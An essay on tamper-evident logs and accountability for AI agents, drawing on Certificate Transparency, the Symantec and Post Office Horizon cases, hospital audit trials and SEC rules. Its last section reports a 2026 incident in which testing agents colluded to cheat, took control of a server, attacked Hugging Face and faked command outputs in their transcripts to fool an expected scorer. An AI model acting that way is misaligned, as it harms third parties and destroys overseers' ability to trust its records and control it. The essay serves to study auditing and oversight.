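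The GDPR gives the driver some help beyond its exemption for legal claims, though this help is of little use once the data are gone. Under Article 18, the driver can ask the insurer to keep data that the driver still needs but the insurer doesn't. If a decision falls under the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, the EDPB says the person must be able to contest it, regardless of what the blockchain records.

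A simple improvement would be for the insurer to give the driver copies of the payload, its random value, an inclusion proof and a signed head at the time of the decision. Together these would usually take up a few kilobytes. The insurer could then destroy its own key on schedule. Two years later, the driver could show a court the payload, and the court could verify that it matched the hash in A4. This would reduce the personal data the insurer holds without weakening the driver's case.

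People lose documents, and the payload may name an employee who approved the refusal. The insurer could hash each field separately, with its own random value, and leave the name out of the driver's copy.

Personal copies do not help someone who has to show a pattern. If the driver suspects that the agent refuses more claims from one part of the city, the evidence is in hundreds of other people's payloads. Before destroying those keys, the insurer could have an auditor check how many claims its agent accepted and refused in each district, then record the totals in its log. The totals would preserve some of the evidence, but only for comparisons chosen in advance.

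The timing of a deletion can be evidence too. If the insurer's log records each deletion, as Kodathala's does, a court can compare the deletion date with the date of the driver's complaint. An insurer that destroyed a key two days after receiving a complaint would have to explain why.

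## Evidence from public certificate logs

Certificate Transparency, a system used by web browsers, is probably the largest test so far of append-only logs that outsiders can check. Its logs hold website certificates. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, counted 2.87 billion records, many of them duplicates, in 88 public logs in October 2018.

A website certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name, such as example.com. A company called a certificate authority, or issuer, signs the certificate, and a browser checks it before opening an encrypted connection. Browsers and operating systems come with lists of trusted issuers. Li and colleagues found 386 trusted root certificates, the keys at the top of the system, across the lists of Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple. Most issuers can sign a certificate for any domain, so every website's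 security depends on the least careful issuer.

An attacker who obtains a certificate for a bank's website and can intercept the bank's traffic can pose as the bank, and customers' browsers will show no warning. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, gives the example of DigiNotar, a certificate issuer. Intruders broke in and used its signing key to produce hundreds of rogue certificates. Most browsers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and engineers developed Certificate Transparency to expose such incidents.

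### No log entry, no certificate

An issuer usually logs a certificate before it is finished:

1. The issuer prepares a precertificate, which contains the same data but doesn't work in a browser.
2. It submits the precertificate to several logs, which different organisations run.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, typically 24 hours. This limit is the maximum merge delay.
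4. The issuer puts the timestamps into the finished certificate.
5. A browser rejects the certificate if it lacks timestamps from enough logs that the browser recognises.

Like delta consistency, the maximum merge delay sets a time limit, but for a single log rather than for copies at several sites. A browser accepts the log's promise to add an entry before the log has added it, so auditors have to check afterwards that the entry is there. Other parties, called monitors, download the entries and search them for suspicious certificates.

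The fifth step comes close to guaranteeing completeness, which is the hardest property to guarantee for agents. A dishonest issuer can keep a certificate out of the logs, but browsers that enforce the rule will reject it.

The logs don't check whether the owner of a domain asked for the certificate, so a fraudulent certificate gets its timestamps like any other and works until somebody notices it.

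### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

In January 2015 Symantec, an American security company, accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates, under brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. On 14 September its Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Four days later, *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced that Google had found it in the logs. The precertificate was for an Extended Validation certificate, for which issuers check the customer's identity more thoroughly. Chrome had required issuers to log these certificates since January.

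Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec investigated again and announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

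Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a record kept by the maker of Firefox, dates the practice to April 2009. Symantec had therefore been issuing such certificates for six years when Google spotted one. Chrome had begun requiring one type of certificate to be logged less than nine months earlier. Sleevi thought logging the other types might have exposed the problem sooner, and Google ordered Symantec to log all its certificates from June 2016.

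The second round began on 19 January 2017, when Andrew Ayer, the founder of a company that monitors the logs, posted a list of suspicious entries to a Mozilla mailing list. *Misissued/Suspicious Symantec Certificates* (Ayer, 2017) included four certificates for example.com from the previous July. ICANN, which owns the domain, told Ayer it had not authorised them. Two others each covered test.com and ten similar domains, most of which had unrelated owners. Some certificates gave the customer's location as "Test1" or "1", in South Korea. Three of the example.com certificates named an organisation called Crosscert.

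Two days later Symantec confirmed that one of its partners had issued the certificates. The partner was CrossCert, a Korean company. In the discussion Ayer had started, a reader named Hanno Böck compared the certificates with CrossCert's published audit and noticed that the audit listed only one of the three Symantec signing certificates involved.

Mozilla eventually confirmed 127 wrongly issued certificates. Its investigation found that CrossCert's employees had overridden compliance warnings in Symantec's system. The system logged the overrides, but Symantec had no process for reviewing the log. CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec didn't notice until 2017.

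In March 2017 Google proposed gradually withdrawing trust from Symantec's certificates and said at least 30,000 were affected. That figure probably covers every certificate that Symantec's four partners had issued. Mozilla's record mentions over 10,000 certificates from CrossCert and over 20,000 from the other three partners, which Symantec had agreed to recheck, but lists only 127 as confirmed errors.

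An immediate ban would have broken a large part of the web. In Firefox data, Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of the checks the browser made. Some website owners in the public discussion objected that they would suffer for Symantec's failures. Others replied that browsers could not keep trusting an issuer that had lost its credibility. By July, Google had moved the first cut-off for existing certificates from August 2017 to April 2018.

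Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor, instead of rebuilding its systems, according to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome carried out the plan. Chrome first rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems had issued after 1 December 2017. In April 2018 it rejected those from before June 2016, and in October 2018 it began rejecting the rest. Firefox planned similar steps. Symantec had to start logging every certificate it issued in June 2016, so the certificates Chrome trusted longest were the ones anybody could look up. Google said it rejected the older certificates sooner because they carried the most risk, which is compatible with logging also being a reason.

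### Who found what

The logs often get credit for the whole outcome, but they produced only some of the evidence:

| Finding or result | How it came about |
|---|---|
| The precertificate for google.com | Google searched the logs |
| More test certificates than Symantec had admitted | Google searched the logs again |
| The 164 and 2,458 further certificates | Symantec's second audit, under pressure from Google |
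| The certificates for example.com and the test domains | Ayer searched the logs and asked ICANN |
| The overridden warnings and the narrowed audit | Questions from browser makers and other outsiders |
| Replacement of the certificates and the sale of the business | The browser makers' power to reject certificates |

Mozilla's record contains 15 issues, not counting two that Mozilla removed. Most concern poor audits, badly supervised partners and outdated cryptography. Symantec reported three of them. The logs could not have shown why CrossCert's employees ignored the warnings, because a certificate contains nothing about the procedure used to issue it.

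The logs supplied evidence that Symantec could not dispute, since each certificate was signed with one of its own keys. They also let outsiders check the company's statements, so when Symantec said it had found 23 bad certificates, Google could quickly show that the count was too low. Without the logs, browser makers would have had to rely on Symantec's own investigation, which at first missed most of the bad certificates.

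But evidence without enforcement achieved little in 2015. Symantec dismissed three employees and revised its procedures, yet its partner CrossCert was issuing bad certificates again the following July. By then, the requirement that Symantec log every certificate had been in force for six weeks. CrossCert's employees put "Test1" in an entry that anyone could read, which they probably would not have done if recording alone made people careful. This is only one company, and its employees may not have known about the logs, but the case is some of the most direct evidence available on whether a public record changes conduct by itself, and it favours the forum view.

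### Can monitors find everything?

Ayer reported the example.com certificates about six months after they were issued. A domain owner who wants to find such certificates sooner can download the logs or use a monitor. Li and colleagues calculated that even the smallest sufficient set of logs grew by about 5 million records, or 28 GB, a day in 2018. Few website owners would download that much to protect one domain.

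To find out whether monitors were a good substitute, the researchers tested five that offered a search service. They searched for the certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites and 5,000 chosen at random from the rest of the top million. Nobody has a complete list of the certificates for a domain, so the researchers pooled the results of all five monitors and counted what each had missed. For 18 of the top 1,000 sites, no monitor returned anything.

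| Monitor | Certificates missed, 1,000 most popular sites | Sites with incomplete results, out of 982 | Certificates missed, 1,000 sites ranked below 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 | 0.2% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 | 0.8% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 | 6.0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 164 | 0.9% |
| Google | 52.3% | 546 | 6.7% |

The researchers traced some gaps to particular faults. crt.sh left records in its queue for days, and in some cases over a year, before processing them. Google's monitor often left out certificates that the logs held only as precertificates. These made up 77% of the certificates it missed among the top sites. Censys told the researchers that it might have lost data while moving its database.

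Ayer, who runs SSLMate, disputes the results. When Leonardo Kimura asked on a mailing list whether anyone had fixed the problem (Kimura 2023, in *Reliability of Monitors*), Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first page of SSLMate's multi-page answers, counted some certificates that no browser would accept, and used a flawed method to match precertificates to certificates. He also wrote that they could not name any valid certificate that was missing.

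Ayer has a commercial interest, but the numbers partly support him. Reading only the first page would miss the most certificates for sites that have many, and SSLMate's share of missing certificates falls from 47.1% for the most popular sites to 0.9% for the least popular. The researchers also report that SSLMate refused searches for four very large domains. The 47.1% is therefore a poor measure of SSLMate's reliability.

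But his reply doesn't account for the other monitors' faults. In a separate experiment, the researchers obtained 102 certificates for their own domains, so they knew what the monitors should return. Four monitors, including SSLMate, returned all of them within eight hours. Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 about four weeks later. This experiment is small but more convincing than the large one, because it doesn't depend on pooling the monitors' own results.

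A later study, *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), describes a program that compares monitors and looks for the causes of any differences. In a 52-day trial in early 2020 and some follow-up experiments, the program found 14 potential faults in six monitors. One monitor, Entrust Search, treated capital and lowercase letters as different. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBoOK.cOm", which browsers treat as www.facebook.com, and a search for the lowercase address would not have found it.

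That kind of fault worries the researchers more than random gaps because an attacker can exploit it. Sun and colleagues also report that the logs were growing by about 15 million records a day in 2022, up from 6 million in 2018, so running one's own monitor has become less practical.

If a monitor misses a certificate, the domain owner may be unable to hold anyone responsible. Matt Palmer, who also took part in the discussion Kimura started, thought the monitor should guarantee complete results by contract. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyses a version of the system with receipts that make a monitor's failures provable. A domain owner could then test a monitor at random, or use several monitors to check one another.

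### How many people are watching

There seems to be no public count of the domain owners who watch the logs, either themselves or through a monitor. Even a well-equipped owner can miss an entry. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian issuer, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by Cloudflare. The certificates were in the logs and Cloudflare had its own monitoring service, but the company learned of them only in September 2025, after an outsider drew attention to them. Cloudflare acknowledged that its alerts had not covered certificates for numerical addresses. Microsoft trusted Fina, but Chrome and Firefox did not, which limited the danger.

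Not every site owner has to watch the logs, because one person can search them on behalf of everyone, as Ayer did in 2017. But a volunteer can report only certificates that look wrong to an outsider, such as one naming "Test1" in South Korea. A carefully made certificate for a small shop's website would look normal to everyone except the shop's owner, who probably isn't checking the logs.

### When a log fails

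Logs fail fairly often. Of the 88 that Li and colleagues counted in 2018, 40 were running normally, 19 had shut down, 13 were running with errors, 3 had stopped accepting entries, and 13 had no monitor. Chrome had disqualified 6 of the 32 logs whose keys it contained, and 5 of those 6 had shut down. The researchers found no evidence, in published comparisons of signed heads, that any log had shown different versions to different readers.

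In mid-2021, an outsider detected a fault in a log called Yeti 2022. One bit in one of its stored hashes had changed, probably because of a hardware error, and DigiCert, which ran the log, signed a head that included the wrong hash. When Ayer's monitor downloaded the entries and rebuilt the tree, it got a different head. DigiCert could not correct the hash without contradicting the head it had already signed, so it closed the log to new certificates and opened a replacement.

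The Merkle tree worked as intended here, since someone with no access to DigiCert's machines detected one wrong bit among millions of entries. Websites kept working because their certificates also had timestamps from other logs. A firm that keeps its agents' records in one log has no such backup, and a similar fault could make that log fail every later check even though nobody tampered with it.

Newer logs are simpler to run. In 2024, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, introduced a design called Sunlight, which publishes the tree as ordinary files that any web server can serve. Google's Tessera library structures logs similarly. A Sunlight log adds an entry to the tree before it returns the timestamp, usually within seconds, so readers no longer have to wait a day to check that the entry was added. Let's Encrypt announced in 2025 that it would close its older logs. Firefox began to require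 timestamps in February 2025, about seven years after Chrome and Apple.

### Certificates and agents' decisions

Certificate Transparency shows that the mathematics of tamper-evident logs works at very large scale, and that outsiders can use the logs to catch a powerful company breaking the rules. The conditions that made this possible are mostly missing for AI agents.

| | Website certificates | Agents' decisions |
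|---|---|---|
| Content | Public, since every visitor's browser receives it | Often private or commercially sensitive |
| Form | One standard format | Payments, messages, deleted files and much else |
| Without a log entry | Browsers reject the certificate | The decision usually takes effect anyway |
| Who can recognise a bad entry | The domain's owner, and sometimes a stranger | Usually someone who knows the facts of the case |
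| Who can impose consequences | A few browser makers, worldwide | A different regulator, court or client in each field |

Volunteers are much less useful when log entries are private. Ayer noticed the bad certificates because he could read them. He would have seen nothing odd if the logs had contained only hashes, which is what most proposals for agent ledgers recommend.

In the insurance case, the driver, like a domain owner, can check a decision better than a stranger can, because the driver knows roughly what the repair should cost. The personal copies that would help the driver contest a refused claim years later would also let the driver check a decision straight away, without a public log. The copies would avoid the main weakness of monitors, which is having to find a customer's few entries among billions.

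The difference in enforcement matters most. The bank is most like the browser because it could refuse any large payment that lacked timestamps from two independent logs. But the insurer can move its account to a less demanding bank, whereas a website's owner cannot choose which browser visitors use. Even with that advantage, Google took until October 2018 to finish removing an issuer it had caught in September 2015. A rule that all banks had to follow, perhaps through their shared payment network, would be much harder to avoid.

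Such a rule, like any check that relies on the bank, can cover only actions that need someone else's cooperation. If the insurer's agent denies the driver's claim, the decision takes effect without anyone having to accept it, and the driver goes unpaid whether or not the recorder wrote an entry.

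## Evidence from workplaces, hospitals and courts

Evidence from hospitals and offices shows how people behave under logging better than the Symantec case does, and a British court case shows how a detailed record affected people accused of losing money. None of this evidence compares a tamper-evident record with an ordinary one, so it can show whether records matter but only suggest whether making them tamper-evident does.

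### A warning email at a hospital

Hospitals often let staff open almost any patient's file because a doctor may need one urgently. They rely on logs to catch misuse. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, tested the effect of responding to those logs. Between January and July 2018, monitoring software at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 medical staff who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. The researchers randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email that night, saying that the hospital had identified them as opening a record for no known work-related purpose and that this violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 were not contacted.

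| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again by the end of July | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Average violations per person, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, and then disciplined people in both groups. The email therefore worked before anyone was punished, although staff who received it may well have expected punishment.

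The software logged everyone, so the trial tested the effect of responding to logs, not the effect of logging itself. The unwarned group provides the closest evidence of how logging affects people when nobody acts on the log. Two in five of them broke the rule again, an average of three to four times each, and the software recorded every instance. But all 444 had already broken the rule once despite the logging, so the trial cannot show how many of their colleagues the log had deterred from looking at all.

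All four repeat violations in the warned group, and 313 of the 326 in the other group, involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. These employees seem to have been following the care of a particular person, perhaps a relative or a colleague, which the hospital allows only with prior written authorisation. Some may not have realised that they needed it. The email both reminded them of the rule and showed that someone had noticed, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

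The result warrants some caution. Culbertson runs Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, and MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists Protenus as the lead sponsor. The paper's title describes the trial as "nonrandomized", but its text describes random selection, and the registry entry lists the trial as randomised. The methods section mentions a statistical test of hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs, which must be left over from another paper. The gap between 2% and 40% is far too large to be chance, but one hospital and one vendor are weak evidence for a general rule.

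As far as the paper describes, the hospital kept an ordinary log, and the result did not depend on tamper evidence. The hospital was monitoring its employees, who did not run the log. The problem is harder when the operator of a ledger has something to hide.

### Screens that remind people of the log

In *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2013) used written scenarios to measure people's intentions to break an access policy. Those intentions were substantially weaker when people felt identifiable, knew that the system logged them, knew that somebody audited the logs, or sensed other people in the system.

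In *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015) turned these four ideas into pictures on a login screen. They invited 1,190 employees of a large private American university to take a survey, and 318 completed it. Everyone invited could open academic records covering about 1.5 million people. Each employee read a story in which someone broke the access policy, then saw four versions of the login screen, chosen at random from the 16 possible combinations. After each version, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to do the same, which produced 1,272 ratings. They also answered questions about how accountable they would feel.

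| What the login screen showed | Average rise in felt accountability, on a scale from 3 to 21 |
|---|---|
| The employee's own photo, name and job title | 0.79 |
| Signs that somebody evaluates what users do | 1.12 |
| Signs that the system logs what users do | 1.21 |
| Signs that colleagues are online | 0.32 |

The intention to break the policy fell by 0.187 of a point for every extra point of felt accountability. Vance and colleagues call this a very large effect because they multiply it by 32, the full range of changes in accountability in their data. No screen came close to a 32-point change. All four elements together raised accountability by 3.4 points, which implies that intention fell by about 0.6 on the ten-point scale. The elements may also have lowered intentions directly, by perhaps a few tenths of a point each. These gains are modest, though useful for a few pictures on a login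 screen.

The larger problem is that nobody in the survey opened a record. Employees only told researchers whether they would break a rule their employer had trained them to follow. Labels on the screens also showed which elements were present or missing, so many participants could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. Vance and colleagues tested for a bias towards socially acceptable answers and report finding none. They still recommend counting real violations before and after such a change, because they measured only intentions. The hospital trial did measure conduct, and hundreds of people in it opened records in a system that was logging them.

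The screens also did not show whether anyone could alter the log, so the experiment tested visible logs, not tamper-evident ones. The finding applies mainly to the humans who supervise an AI agent, rather than to the agent itself. If the insurer required an employee to approve large payments, the approval screen could show the employee's name and the entry the recorder is about to write. This would cost almost nothing, and the evidence suggests it might make some people read the amount before approving it.

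### When people resent or avoid the record

Vance and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability did harm when supervisors were abusive, and other work on how employees can misuse computers more when monitoring feels invasive or unjust. In a follow-up, Eargle, Vance and Lowry report that the effect of accountability also depends on how impulsive people are and how serious they think the violation is, so some employees may barely respond even if accountability works on average.

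*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey of employees' intentions with 303 responses from a large Taiwanese medical centre, found that employees were more willing to follow the privacy policy if they expected punishment to be severe or certain. Computer monitoring changed the link between the certainty of punishment and willingness to comply. The researchers recommended that hospitals use monitoring, but no more than the regulations require.

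People can also keep things out of the record. In *HIV Care Providers' Attitudes regarding Mobile Phone Applications and Web-Based Dashboards*, an interview study, a case manager tried to avoid email with patients because "things are written down". The case manager was worried about patients' confidentiality, not auditors, so this is at most an example of how conscientious staff can avoid a channel because it leaves a written record.

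In a clearer example from Wall Street, the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion in September 2022 against 16 firms that had failed to preserve text messages in which staff discussed business on personal phones. Convenience probably explains many of those messages, but strict record-keeping rules had not stopped staff from using unrecorded channels, much as the insurer's agent in the earlier example paid a claim through a script. No study seems to have measured whether making a log tamper-evident moves more communication to unrecorded channels, but an operator that introduces such a log should expect some of this.

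### The Post Office's audit store

Subpostmasters run most of Britain's branch post offices under contract to the Post Office. From 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu operated. If the cash in a branch fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster responsible. It suspended some subpostmasters, dismissed others and prosecuted many.

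A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. In July 2025 the public inquiry reported that about 1,000 people had been convicted on the basis of Horizon data.

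Fujitsu's audit store held a full record of activity in each subpostmaster's branch, including keystrokes at the counter. The store was write-once, so people could read the data repeatedly but should not have been able to change it. Fraser considered this data "the best evidence available" of what had happened.

The Post Office rarely looked at the audit store, which Fujitsu controlled, and had to request extracts from it. The contract covered a certain number of requests a year, and further ones cost hundreds of pounds each. Some internal documents suggest that the price discouraged staff from asking. When the Post Office challenged a subpostmaster, it usually relied on management data from other systems, including one called Credence. In 2011 the Post Office's auditors, Ernst & Young, found that an outside supplier's developers could make uncontrolled changes to Credence's software and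 data. Several users could also alter reports that the Post Office might use as evidence.

A case from October 2012 shows the difference between Credence and the audit data. A customer at the Lepton branch paid a telephone bill of £76.09. Credence recorded that the subpostmaster had then reversed the payment, so the Post Office asked him for the money. He paid, but denied the reversal and hired a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer eventually checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment. Fraser observed that if the man had paid without disputing the reversal, the Post Office would have kept money it was not owed and nobody would have learned of the error.

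In court, the Post Office's barrister called it unrealistic to "crack open" a sealed store hundreds of times a day. Fraser, the judge, pointed out that reading a write-once record does not break any seal. In many years the Post Office issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts, and he agreed that most of them did not need the audit data. But he saw no good reason to ignore that data in a serious dispute, especially when someone faced dismissal or prosecution.

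Fujitsu's staff could also insert, change or delete transactions in branch accounts remotely, without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had only limited access, mostly to read data. According to Fraser, Fujitsu tried to keep the extent of its powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and it may not have fully told the Post Office about them either. For years, Fujitsu recorded what subpostmasters typed in far more detail than what its own engineers did to their accounts. Its records of how staff used their most powerful access rights were inadequate, a fault it seems to have corrected in about 2017.

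The people accused saw little of this. In many of the cases that reached the Court of Appeal, nobody had obtained the audit data for the original prosecution. Subpostmasters also lacked Fujitsu's internal files on known errors. In one file, from February 2006, an engineer wrote that a problem had existed for years and affected some branches most weeks. In others, Fujitsu ruled out user error and then closed the case under a misleading code. Fujitsu did not hand over about 5,000 of its known-error records until September 2019, months after the trial ended.

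### What a tamper-evident ledger would have changed

| What went wrong | Likely effect of a tamper-evident ledger |
|---|---|
| Bugs produced wrong balances | None, since the ledger would have preserved the wrong balances |
| Fujitsu staff could change past transactions | Subpostmasters could have detected changes if they held signed heads |
| Fujitsu kept poor records of its staff's access | None, unless staff had to work through a gateway that recorded them |
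| The audit store had some gaps and duplicates | Sequence numbers would have made many of them visible |
| The Post Office relied on Credence | None by itself |
| Subpostmasters could not get the audit data | None, unless the design gave each branch a copy |
| Fujitsu did not tell subpostmasters about known bugs | None |

Most of the damage came from people who had a good record and did not use it. The audit store could have helped with two of the four steps of accountability, reconstruction and attribution. But the Post Office, which was also the accuser and sometimes the prosecutor, decided whether anyone took those steps, and a better hash function would not have changed its decision in July 2016. That month its chief executive asked for a point-by-point answer to a published account of errors in Horizon, and later the same day a senior manager told the staff concerned to stand down.

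The case does support one part of the verification view, that an operator may be an adversary. Only Fujitsu knew what its engineers could do, and it was not open about it. If every branch had held signed heads of its own segment, a subpostmaster could have shown that somebody had altered an old transaction, without relying on Fujitsu's account of its own powers. New transactions inserted from outside need a different protection. The branch terminal could have signed each genuine transaction with a key that Fujitsu did not hold, so any inserted one would have lacked the signature.

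Signatures could also have made matters worse. If a bug in the terminal had created a false transaction, the terminal might have signed it, and a prosecutor could have presented the signature from the subpostmaster's own key to the jury as proof of theft. The audit data helped the Lepton subpostmaster because it was detailed enough to distinguish what he had done from what the system had done. For AI agents, this is a reason to record what the model proposed separately from what ran before spending much on cryptography.

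The cheapest remedy would have been to give subpostmasters access to their own branch's audit data whenever they disputed a shortfall. Many would have needed help to read it, as Fraser acknowledged, but an accountant or defence lawyer could have helped them. This access would have helped them more than hashes of records they could not obtain.

### Why the SEC accepted an alternative to write-once storage

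American regulators had also noticed that protected copies often go unread. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gives this as a main reason for no longer requiring write-once storage. The old rule dated from 1997, when firms kept electronic records mostly on optical discs. By 2022 brokers ran their businesses on systems that changed with every trade, and many kept a second, write-once copy only to satisfy the rule. One firm told the SEC that its write-once system was expensive to build and maintain and had no use beyond compliance.

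The SEC's examiners seldom asked for the write-once copies, because the working records were easier to search. They did ask for them when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

The new audit-trail option lets brokers rely on their working systems alone. Goodwin's *SEC Revamps Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022) notes that these systems must be able to recreate the original and interim versions of a changed record. Several trade groups had wanted a looser rule that asked only for "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a result it could test. An examiner can ask to see the original version of a changed record, but it is much harder to test whether controls are appropriate.

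The SEC designed the audit trail to protect records as effectively as write-once storage. It plausibly does so against honest mistakes and employees who cannot alter the trail. The case is weaker when the firm itself is under suspicion, because the rule does not require the firm to give a hash to anyone else.

The brokers and the Post Office had similar protected copies that few people consulted. Such a copy is worth having when someone suspects that records were altered, the situation described in the SEC's exception. An operator of AI agents can prepare for such a dispute without storing everything twice by keeping a searchable audit trail in its working system and sending a signed head of that trail to an outsider every day. Its staff would then use the same record that a court might later check, and would be more likely to notice errors in it.

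## What records have done in AI incidents and audits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work alone found a way to exchange messages and help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

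OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside investigation the same day by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes which records the investigators received and how far they trusted them.

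| Record | Holder | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, which METR studied over six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Messages the agents left for one another on an internal server | OpenAI | A copy of 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Security alerts | OpenAI | OpenAI's own summary |
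| Logs from Hugging Face's platform and from an outside sandbox the agents used | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own reconstruction |

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of its own investigation. The company says it recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July from the sandbox's logs and matched them with its own platform's logs.

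OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials after detecting the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same storage account. Ordinary logs were enough to show whose agents were responsible, because the companies held separate records and neither disputed the match.

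### What METR could not verify

METR could not search OpenAI's systems and had to work with what OpenAI supplied. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators described the limits of their data, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

To test whether this set was complete, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The results suggested that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The check was useful and required only a second record, without cryptography. But OpenAI held both records, so the check might have missed events that the company had removed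 from both.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not recover them with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the missing times and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' software environments sometimes reset and wiped the latest part of the record.

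The agents had also falsified some of the transcripts. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up that check. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, in which the result of a command was fake. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but its search missed at least one known case, and METR could not rule out subtler ones.

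OpenAI's report, by contrast, states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that METR's findings prove this false. They don't prove it, because OpenAI's monitors may read a different log from the transcripts METR received. Still, OpenAI's and METR's accounts are hard to reconcile, and outsiders have no independent record to check them against.

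METR also could not rule out significant changes to the message board, though it concluded they were unlikely. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the computers it ran on. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw them succeed.

The LessWrong post proposes that a program outside the agent's control sign each record of a tool call, and that the records be timestamped and linked by hashes. The location of the signing program would matter most. In July the agents replaced part of the software that ran their commands, and a signing program in that part would have signed the fake results. Sequence numbers would have exposed the activity lost in resets. The hash links would have helped only if someone outside OpenAI had received signed copies of the latest hash during the attack, and METR did not begin work until 29 July,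 16 days after the attack ended.

The agents themselves had started using digital signatures. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published public keys. They had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. METR found one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Even a perfect log would have been very hard to read, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. METR therefore delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using free credits from OpenAI worth about $400,000. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack and ran about 5% of the agents. METR reports that the model made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and might have lied without the investigators noticing. Even if auditors can prove that a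 record is unchanged, they may still depend on a model that nobody can fully trust to read it for them.

### Alerts came before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own chronology supports this:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop the test |
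| 5 July | After the server failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably responsible |

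OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board. It concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It also claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not test this claim because checking OpenAI's report was outside its remit.

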